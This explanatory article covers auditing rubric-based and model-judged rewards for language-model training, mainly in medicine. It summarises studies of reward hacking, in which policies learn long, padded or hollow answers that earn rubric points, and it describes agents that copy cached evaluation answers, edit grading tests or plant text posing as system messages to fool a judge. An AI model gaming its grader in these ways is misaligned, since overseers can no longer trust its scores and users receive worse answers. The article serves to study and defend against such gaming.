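# Why Auditing Rubric-Based and Model-Judged Rewards Takes Subject Experts

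## What are rubric-based and model-judged rewards, and what does an audit look for?

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, the attempt receives a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that attempts like the high-reward ones become more frequent. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a word for any rule that picks the next action. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the next action is the next piece of text.

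For some tasks, a short script can compute the reward by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or by running software against a set of tests, and returning 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works only where somebody has the right answer, or a test for it, beforehand. A question about whether to change a patient's medication has no answer key. It has several good answers and many bad ones, and comparing strings cannot separate them. A *model-judged reward* instead uses a second language model, the *judge*, to read the policy's answer and assign the score. A *rubric-based reward* gives the judge a written list of things to check, the *rubric*, with a weight on each item, or *criterion*.

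### Why rubrics spread to fields without an answer key

The simplest judged reward is a score from 1 to 10 for the whole answer. An older method trains a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models favor superficial traits such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds that a single number is hard to interpret, since it doesn't show what the answer got right.

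Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tried rubrics instead. Language models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. A small policy then wrote 16 answers to each question, the judge scored them, and the training algorithm shifted the policy towards the answers that scored higher than the rest. In a side experiment on medical conversations, a policy trained on the 1-to-10 mark alone reached 23.9% on a held-out test. Policies trained with rubrics reached 35.9% when models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, 34.8% when physicians wrote them, and 32.0% when models wrote them without reference answers.

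That test was also scored with rubrics, so part of the gain may reflect skill at earning rubric points. But the team also found a smaller gain, up to 7% in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions, which are marked without rubrics. By 2026 experts had written rubrics for law, finance, consulting and scientific research as well as medicine. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that most of them are still a weighted sum of plain-language checklist items that a person or a model has to judge.

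Gunjal and colleagues also set out requirements for a good rubric, including that a judge should be able to assess each item in isolation, without specialist knowledge. This makes the checking easy. It also has large consequences for auditing, because the specialist knowledge has to go into the rubric when someone writes it. A judge working down the list has no instruction to look for anything else.

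### HealthBench's format

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known collection of expert-written rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending in a message that a model must answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a line of text, a nonzero number of points from −10 to +10, and one of five labels: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Positive points are for content the physicians wanted in the answer, and negative points are for errors and dangers.

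In one of the harder cases, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has had a large bleed into a joint, that the team has given clotting factor, and that the blood pressure is still dropping. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a company's paper on its own medical assistant, list four criteria for the reply:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the clinician to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 |
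| Fails to direct the clinician to call for emergency help | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives specific dosing | +8 |

The company's assistant mentioned fluids but did not call for help. HealthBench adds up the points of all criteria met, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive points, which gives −3/25 here. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative case score to zero. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts 79 of the conversations for Japan, applies this limit only to the average over all cases.

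The last criterion in the table rewards giving a specific dose but doesn't state the correct one. Unless the judge can identify the correct dose of clotting factor for such a patient, it will accept any specific figure. A policy that leaves out the dose because it is uncertain loses eight points.

### From verdicts to a reward

HealthBench is a test, but the same sort of list can be used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole procedure. The judge receives the question, the policy's answer and all the criteria, and returns a short explanation and a true or false for each criterion. Its instructions allow "true" only if the answer satisfies every part of a criterion, except that one example from the list is enough when the criterion uses words like "such as" or "including". For a negative criterion, "true"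 means that the fault is present. The rubric, the judge, its instructions and the scoring rule together make up the *grader*, and a flaw in any of them affects the policy's training.

The scoring rule is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. In words: add the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets, add the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, and divide by the sum of all the absolute weights. The result lies between 0 and 1. With one criterion of weight 1, "matches the known answer", the formula shrinks to the verifiable reward of mathematics and code. Unlike HealthBench's rule it pays for faults avoided, so the haemophilia reply, which earned nothing above, would earn 7/35, or 0.20.

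In an invented example, a patient asks about treatment for a new diagnosis, and the rubric has four criteria: recommends the first-line drug (+10), mentions kidney function (+6), advises follow-up (+4), and tells the patient to stop an existing medicine abruptly (−5). The absolute weights sum to 25. One answer names the right drug, explains why the kidneys matter, arranges follow-up, and leaves the patient's other medicines alone, but gives the dose as 5,000 milligrams instead of the correct 500. It meets the three positive criteria and avoids the negative one, so its reward is 25/25. A terse answer that gives the right drug and dose and advises follow-up, but doesn't mention kidney function, gets 19/25.

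| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full, with a tenfold overdose | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Full, correct dose | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Full, correct dose, but tells the patient to stop an existing medicine abruptly | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Terse and correct, omits kidney function | 19/25 = 0.76 |
| Blank | 5/25 = 0.20 |

The first two rows have equal scores, so training on this rubric would push the policy neither towards overdoses nor away from them. It would favour full answers over terse ones, whatever figures they contain. In the third row, the rubric lists the fault and the judge catches it, but the answer still outscores the harmless one, because the fault loses 5 points while the harmless answer misses 6 for not mentioning kidneys.

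Real rubrics can miss errors like the overdose. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two medical answers that receive indistinguishable scores even though one contains a hundredfold dose error.

### False credit and rubric gaps

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better. The people whom the research organisation Epoch AI interviewed about training environments (the packages of tasks and graders that developers train on) named resistance to it as a leading mark of quality. Reward hacking can happen without a trick or a mistake by the judge. In the overdose example, all four of the judge's verdicts are right, but no criterion covers the error. This lack of coverage is called a *rubric gap*.

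Suppose the terse answer adds the words "and have the usual blood tests". The judge infers that the usual tests include one for kidney function and marks the criterion as met, so the reward rises from 0.76 to 1.00 even though the answer still doesn't mention kidneys. This is *false credit*, where the judge marks a criterion as met when it is not. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "Vacuous Credit" when the required information or action is absent.

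An experimenter can tell false credit from rubric gaps by changing one part of the grader at a time. To isolate false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues keep the answers and the rubric fixed, change the judge, and count the criteria that the training judge credits but three stronger models all reject. To find rubric gaps, they have strong judges compare answers first with the rubric and then without it, and look for cases where the preference reverses. They acknowledge that the strong judges are a better reference but can still be wrong, since models may share blind spots. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the complementary test, which keeps the judge and changes the criteria. On the same answers, training appeared to produce a gain under criteria about coverage but a loss under criteria written by physicians, so the difference came from the criteria.

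The two problems also need different remedies. A better judge would refuse the points for "the usual blood tests" but would still give the overdose answer full marks. Adding a fifth criterion, such as "gives a dangerous dose" at −10, would bring the total weight to 35. If the judge recognised the dose as dangerous, the overdose answer would fall to 25/35, or 0.71, and the terse correct answer would rise to 29/35, or 0.83, which puts the two in the right order. If the judge didn't recognise the danger, the overdose answer would score 1.0 again, and the rubric gap would have become false credit. Stating the correct dose in the criterion is more reliable, because a judge ignorant of pharmacology can then compare two numbers. But someone has to know the correct dose and think to include it in the rubric.

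Graders also score some sound advice too low, and a policy trained on those scores learns to stop giving it. Hisada and colleagues found this problem when they adapted HealthBench for Japan. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the name of the drug in the criterion would have penalised an accurate statement about the ingredients of the Japanese product. The judge's verdict differed between plain machine translation and their physician-reviewed version on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same thing twice. Some criteria are also badly constructed. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) points out that a physician's authorship may guarantee that a criterion is clinically correct but not that it measures well. In HealthBench Professional, a companion set for clinicians, the screening model flagged 29.6% of the criteria as combining several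 requirements.

### What the engineer looks for and what the expert looks for

An *audit* is a search for answers that a grader scores wrongly. Auditors have quite different training, and they look in different places.

A security engineer looks for ways the policy can get the score without doing the task. One way is to find leaked answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents (language models that can use tools and open files) that found cached results of earlier evaluations in their workspace and copied the expected output word for word. An agent that can edit the test files that grade it can also pass without solving the task. A third way is to write text that manipulates the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a check for this before training starts. It measures how often a judge, set up exactly as it will be in training, accepts an answer that consists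 of a planted verdict or of text posing as a system message.

Much of this search is already automated. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor of agent benchmarks, which found that the worst flaws lay in the shared design and exposed almost every task at once. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models attacked 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the grading code and found a way to cheat in 409 of them (22%). The findings are also fairly easy to confirm, at least where the task is to write code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirms an exploit by running it and comparing it with the known correct fix. Recognizing that an agent has copied the answer from a file doesn't require knowledge of medicine or law.

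Once the engineer has checked that the files are locked, the tests are out of reach and the answer contains nothing aimed at the judge, the subject expert, a person qualified in the field of the task, asks whether the answer is true and whether it leaves out anything that matters. The overdose answer would pass every check in the last two paragraphs, and to a reader without medical training, 5,000 milligrams looks no stranger than 500. It is a *near-miss answer*, a good answer made wrong by one decisive change. Experts also look for the *hollow answer*, which names the topics a specialist would expect but says nothing of substance about them. In software, one person often does both jobs, since an engineer who audits a coding task knows the subject. In medicine, law, mathematics and research, the engineer and the expert are usually different people.

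The argument for using subject experts in the second search is that finding wrong answers that a grader scores too highly takes someone who knows the field well enough to see the errors. There are serious reasons to doubt this. A strong judge model may contain more pharmacological knowledge than most physicians have, and an automated attacker can generate thousands of nearly correct answers. The physicians who wrote the rubric may also have put enough of their knowledge into it that nobody has to consult them again.

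## How can an answer collect a rubric's points without the substance?

A policy can learn to give hollow answers without planning to cheat. Training makes higher-scoring answers more common, including those that the judge graded generously or that merely mentioned more rubric items. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tracked this process through whole training runs.

Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which produced them without any experts. Several language models wrote criteria from reference answers, a further step merged the lists, and a last step added criteria to separate excellent answers from exceptional ones. Medical questions ended up with more than 30 criteria on average.

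Each field had two main training runs, identical except for the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that anyone can download. Three leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel and were not used in training. Judged against the panel's majority, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria on answers from the untrained policy. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

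### The exploitation rate

A rising reward mixes real improvement with points that a better judge would refuse. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the policy had just begun to earn. Every 25 training steps they had the current policy answer the same 300 test questions, and they computed the *exploitation rate*:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in A_t\cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in A_t} w_c}$$

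Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$ and $t$ is the training step. $A_t$ is the set of criteria, over all the test questions, that the training judge credits at step $t$ but did not credit 25 steps earlier. $B_t$ is the subset of $A_t$ that all three panel models reject. Suppose the judge newly credits five criteria, with weights 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3. All three panel models reject one criterion of weight 5 and one of weight 3, and two of the three reject the criterion of weight 4. The rate is 8/20, or 40%, because the criterion with the split vote counts only in the denominator.

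Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge.

The 65% rate covers only the newest credits, so it does not mean that two thirds of the policy's whole reward was false. The rate may also have risen partly because the policy had already earned the points it could earn honestly, leaving more doubtful ones among the new credits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a broader measure, the overclaim fraction, which includes every criterion that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, regardless of when the policy learned to earn it.

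The damage also showed in other scores. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. On HealthBench, the same policy peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

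Because the panel consists of models, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel models scored 79.4 to 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. It agrees with the experts about as well as the panel does, so where the two disagree, the experts might side with either.

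GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, only a few points lower, which makes the 65% and 75% look surprising. But the experts had marked ordinary answers from older models, and training favours the answers that the judge gets wrong. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training.

The team also tried a warning signal that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. The difference, called the *self-internalization gap*, is small when the policy has learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and under the weak judge it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. An engineer could use it to decide when to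 stop training, but it can't reveal a rubric gap, because it compares the policy with answers written to follow the same rubric.

### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence per case describing what the judge had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted the sentences.

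In 36.0% of the cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to include instructions for a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate once a week and a warning that taking it daily can be fatal. An answer that gives only the weekly schedule earns full points from a judge that checks just the first half. The judges made this error despite explicit instructions to refuse credit if any part was missing.

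In 34.6% of these cases, the judge treated something unstated as stated. Suppose the question is why a shrew has to eat almost constantly, and the criterion requires the explanation that small animals have more surface for their volume and so lose heat faster. One answer is that the shrew is tiny and burns through its energy quickly. It gives no mechanism, but the judge supplies one from its own training and gives the answer credit for it.

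The remaining 29.4% were matches at the wrong level of detail. Usually the judge checked only that the answer was on the right topic. For example, one medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. An answer that the blood "changes considerably" in pregnancy is on topic but includes none of this. Less often, in about 8% of all cases, the judge accepted a related concept in place of the required one.

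A grader needs subject knowledge to notice when an answer substitutes a related concept for the right one. Suppose a patient's heart pumps too weakly, and the criterion asks for metoprolol succinate. One answer recommends metoprolol tartrate. Both are forms of the same drug and both lower blood pressure, but only the succinate, which releases the drug slowly, has trial evidence of prolonging life in this condition. Another answer recommends Toprol-XL, which shares no word with the criterion but deserves the points because it is a brand name for metoprolol succinate. A grader who only compared wording would misjudge both answers.

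Much of the remaining false credit looks like careless reading. A person without medical training could catch the missing warning about methotrexate by comparing the answer with the criterion, and a stronger model can too. GPT-OSS-120B produced about a seventh as many false credits as GPT-4o-mini. This weakens the case for using experts to look for false credit and limits it to cases like the two forms of metoprolol.

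It is hard to tell from these data how common such cases are. The shares of the three kinds barely changed between judges, fields or stages of training, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that they reflect basic limits of rubric checking. But GPT-5.4 had instructions to describe every failure without mentioning the topic or any medical content, so categories made from its descriptions cannot show how often a verdict depended on a point of medicine. The categories also leave out the judge's biases towards length or self-praise, which *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies by planting biases in a judge.

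### Points for putting things in

A stronger judge reduced false credit, but it did not make the answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. With the rubric in hand, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

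| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness rose, and the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. Results in science were closer to parity, but the policy trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

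To find out what the rubrics rewarded, the team had a model classify 12,956 criteria. *Presence criteria* reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, while *absence criteria* reward it for avoiding errors or a named fault. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%; the rest was unclassified.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
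|---|---|---|---|
| Names a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a required style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
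| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Safety disclaimers gained the most, about 35 points. A policy can add advice to consult a healthcare provider to almost any answer, so these are among the easiest points on the list to earn. Specific statements, which require knowledge, gained about 12 points.

The imbalance follows from how people and models write rubrics. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer contains, but nobody can list every way an answer can go wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubric-based rewards substantially reduce policies' tendency to score high with poor answers. Yet its prompt for writing rubrics asks for a criterion for every element of a perfect response, including supporting details, which is likely to produce presence criteria.

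HealthBench is less lopsided, since its physicians wrote many negative criteria: 76.1% of the weight is on presence and 22.5% on absence. On its questions, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy while judges without it preferred the untrained one in 33% of the decided cases, compared with 70% on the model-written rubrics. Because three quarters of the weight is still on presence, a high HealthBench score doesn't rule the problem out. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on it, above GPT-5 at 67.2, after training on rubrics of the kind that Mahmoud and colleagues examined.

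### What causes the fall in quality

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. They compared each question with itself at eight stages of training, because hard questions tend to have both low scores and many errors, which would hide the pattern. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not change with the presence score (−0.01). This suggests that longer answers contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between runs could be chance.

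*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with the same policy and medical questions but a different training judge. The share of presence criteria met rose by 15.0 points and the share of absence criteria met fell by 3.2, close to the original figures. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's on only 3.1% of the questions.

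They then changed the reward to see what would help. Raising the weights of the absence criteria lifted the win rate only to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, that everything in the answer be necessary and that everything be correct, gave 4.3%. A larger change worked much better. Their reward, FORK, splits the answer into sentences and has a judge decide which ones are both correct and useful for some criterion. The share that passes is the precision $P$, the usual weighted coverage of the rubric is the recall $R$, and in the simplest version the reward is

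$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer scores 0.62 if 10 of its 20 sentences pass and it covers 80% of the rubric. Adding ten sentences of padding lowers $P$, the share of sentences that pass, to a third and the score to 0.47, while a reward for coverage alone would stay at 0.80. With FORK, the trained policy beat the untrained one on 68.0% of the medical questions. That supports the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues, because a reward that penalizes padding and errors produced better answers.

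FORK still relies on the rubric to decide what is useful. If a patient needs a warning that no criterion covers, FORK treats a sentence containing it as unnecessary and lowers the score, whereas ordinary scoring would only leave it unrewarded. The correctness check is also limited, because the judge can reject only the errors it recognises, and judges miss many of the medical errors that experimenters plant in good answers.

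*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to adding up the criteria. When each criterion earns its points separately, a policy that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points with easy advice. In one case, the message said only that a baby had a fever. The trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

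The experiment behind this explanation used three training runs for each method. On criteria that physicians had written and the policy had never trained on, the untrained model scored 54.1 and the trained policy 26.0. The experimenters then grouped the training criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, which raised the score to 34.9. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and making smaller changes to other weights produced a score of 25.3, and a version with answers 42% shorter scored 27.1. Adding up the points therefore explains about a third of the loss. Missing penalties could be a second cause, since grouping can't create a criterion that nobody wrote.

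Comparisons made without a rubric vary more than a figure like 78.4% suggests. When Ryu and colleagues tested one of their policies with the judge instructions Mahmoud and colleagues had used, it beat the untrained model on 20.7% of the medical questions. With another set of instructions, the same policy won on 88.6%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different companies both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in science one preferred it in 1.2% of the decided pairs and the other in 90.3%. All three teams used models as judges. When models disagree this widely about which of two answers is better, another model's judgment won't settle it, and someone who knows the science has to read the answers.

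### Wording that pays for keywords

A criterion that begins "mentions" rewards the appearance of a word. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also measured the size of this effect by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and having the training judge score them again. Naming a concrete item from the checklist, without any analysis of it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic did not raise it. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer can therefore score higher after dropping its main advice and adding a technical term.

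Science rubrics were more resistant. Of 300 naming edits, 195 left the reward unchanged, because the criteria tended to require results, such as a derived threshold energy, that a keyword can't supply.

This suggests rewriting the criteria so that an answer has to do something with the item it names. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model did the rewriting under instructions that each criterion state what a good answer to this particular question achieves and what would make it fail, and that no criterion be a list of terms to tick off. The following invented examples concern a patient starting metformin, a diabetes drug, who also has a heart condition:

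| Original criterion | Answer that earns the points | Reworded criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions kidney function | "Kidney function is an important consideration." | Says that the patient must not take metformin if the eGFR, a blood-test estimate of kidney function, is below 30 |
| Describes warning signs such as chest pain, fainting and breathlessness | "Look out for breathlessness." | Names chest pain, fainting and breathlessness, and tells the patient to call an ambulance for any of them |
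| Recommends appropriate follow-up | "Follow up as appropriate." | Asks for a repeat HbA1c, the test of average blood sugar, after about three months |

The judge is not mistaken in giving credit to the short answer in the second row if the judge's instructions, like those of Mahmoud and colleagues, allow one example to satisfy a "such as" criterion.

Each reworded criterion adds a medical fact that the original left out, and the judge may need some medical knowledge to apply it. An answer that rules out metformin in "stage 4 kidney disease or worse" meets the first reworded criterion, because stage 4 begins below an eGFR of 30, but a judge that looks only for the number will reject it.

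The second reworded criterion also has four parts, which invites partial credit. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends a single requirement per criterion, with a clear line between pass and fail. Splitting the criterion makes it easier to judge, but if each part earns its own points, a policy can score for listing three warning signs without mentioning the ambulance. A grader can avoid both problems if the judge checks the parts separately and the scoring rule awards points only when all of them hold.

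Engineers can also write the judge's instructions to discourage keyword matching. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) and *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instruct the judge to go by meaning instead of matching words, and to give no credit for partly satisfying a criterion. *QUBRIC* (2026) has its judge accept a paraphrase but refuse credit where the judge would have to fill a gap, so the answer about the shrew would not get the points. *MetaRubric* bases credit partly on whether the content is supported, and revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors.

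All these methods can run without a subject expert, but they can leave errors in the rubric's subject matter unchecked. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the software accepted a rewritten rubric if every original criterion was in exactly one group and the weights were positive. It did not check whether the new text was medically correct, and the model that wrote the text had only the original checklist to work from. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two cases in which a poor answer earned full reward from a model-written rubric, and automated adversaries can now write many such answers. But if the original checklist says only "mentions kidney function", the rewriting model has to supply the cut-off of 30 from its own knowledge, and somebody has to check that the cut-off is right.

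## Why do serious medical errors leave a rubric score unchanged?

The tenfold overdose in the earlier invented example did not lower the score because it changed none of the judge's verdicts. Farrow and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, measured how often the same thing happens with real rubrics. They made more than 6,000 pairs of medical answers, each consisting of an original and a copy with one planted error, and had a judge score both versions.

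### Paired AUROC

Their main measure is the *paired AUROC*. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, but the paired form needs only a count:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i^+)>S(a_i^-)\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\left[S(a_i^+)=S(a_i^-)\right]\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $a_i^+$ is the good answer in pair $i$, $a_i^-$ is the faulty one, and $S$ is the rubric score. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. A pair counts as 1 if the good answer scores higher, one half if the two tie, and 0 if the faulty answer scores higher.

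Suppose that in ten pairs the good answer scores higher three times, the two answers tie six times, and the faulty answer scores higher once. The paired AUROC is (3 + 6 × ½)/10, or 0.6. A perfect grader gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.5. Ten ties give 0.5, as do five wins and five losses, so the figure is hard to interpret without the counts of wins, ties and losses.

### A test in which the rubric could contain the facts

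Farrow and colleagues began with MedHallu, an existing set of medical questions drawn from research abstracts. Each question comes with a correct answer and a plausible false one, graded easy, medium or hard by how many of three strong models failed to detect the falsehood. They kept 490 pairs of answers, 195 of them hard, and dropped the rest because the correct answers used phrases like "our findings" and the false ones mostly didn't, which would have given the correct answers an unfair advantage.

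They scored every pair with three rubrics. One was a fixed list of 12 general criteria, such as whether the answer is medically accurate. OpenRubrics, a model trained to write rubrics, produced about 8 fairly broad criteria per question. RubricHub's method produced about 29, many of them naming a particular fact. These are the paired AUROCs on the hard pairs:

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B as judge | Llama3-70B as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
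|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| RubricHub | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

With the general rubric, the smallest judge gave the higher score to the false answer more often than to the correct one. With RubricHub's rubrics, the same judge came close to GPT-4.1. A judge needs medical knowledge to decide whether an answer about type 1 diabetes is "factually correct", but it only needs to read the answer to check whether it says that the immune system attacks the insulin-producing cells.

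To test this explanation, the researchers had a model sort RubricHub's criteria for the hard pairs into those that a reference book could settle and those that need judgment. A reference book could settle about 79% of them. When the researchers removed those criteria, the paired AUROC under GPT-4.1 fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs. Deleting four fifths of any rubric would cause some of that rise, and the researchers did not run a comparison with criteria deleted at random. Another count also supports the explanation. Among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, those that a reference book could settle separated the pair about 69% of the time, compared with about 32% for those that need judgment.

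MedHallu was also an unusually easy setting because RubricHub's method received the rest of the abstract that the correct answer came from, which it wouldn't have for a patient's question. The rubric could therefore contain nearly everything needed to identify the false answer. A small language model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well as the rubrics.

### Planting one error at a time

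The main experiment therefore used three benchmarks with rubrics of their own. It took 500 questions from HealthBench and nearly all of HealthBench Professional. It also sampled *LiveMedBench* (2026), a collection of real online cases for which a model, instructed to act as a senior medical examiner, writes the rubrics. The procedure had six steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 model answered the question.
2. Two other models independently decided which of 13 types of error could fit that answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that discusses medication. A type went forward only if both models agreed.
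3. An injecting model introduced one error of that type. It saw the question and the answer but not the rubric.
4. A program compared the two versions and rejected edits that were too large. A dosage error could delete at most six tokens (words or pieces of words) and add at most six.
5. Another model checked that the error was present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. A rejected edit got one more attempt.
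6. The benchmark's usual judge scored each version separately, criterion by criterion.

Four of the 13 types show the range:

| Type of error | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dosage error | A dose, frequency or duration | Prednisolone at 5 mg a day instead of 40 for an asthma flare |
| Threshold error | A number that decides whether someone acts | A higher potassium level before a patient goes to emergency care |
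| Missed contraindication | A treatment becomes one that this patient should not have | Aspirin instead of ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection |
| Fabricated evidence | An invented study or guideline appears | A fictitious registry of 15,000 hair-transplant cases |

The injecting model also had to keep the answer consistent. In one worked example in its instructions, a woman has a blood clot in her leg after a knee replacement, and the answer recommends three months of apixaban, a drug that prevents clotting. The error shortens the course to three weeks, when the risk of another clot is still high. The answer gives the length twice, so the model has to change both mentions, or the contradiction would reveal the error.

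Whether a changed number matters depends on the patient. The paper illustrates threshold errors with a blood-pressure target moved from 130/80 to 135/85. But the checking model's instructions list the same change as an example to reject, because nobody would act differently on it when the patient has dangerously high potassium.

### Did the errors matter to clinicians?

Twelve people reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs: five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist. Two of them looked at each pair, with the changed passage highlighted, and judged whether the change could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. They said it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

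That agreement is weaker than it looks, because two people who each said yes to 80% of the pairs at random would agree on about 68% of them. Agreement also varied by kind of error. Reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs for the nine types in which the altered answer gave a wrong fact or instruction or left out something necessary. They agreed on only 36% for fabricated evidence, overconfidence, an unsupported extra diagnosis and needless urgency. The fictitious hair-transplant registry supported a figure that was already correct, and a physiotherapist thought it would not change what the patient did. A doctor thought it might, since a patient may consent more readily to a treatment that seems to have evidence behind it.

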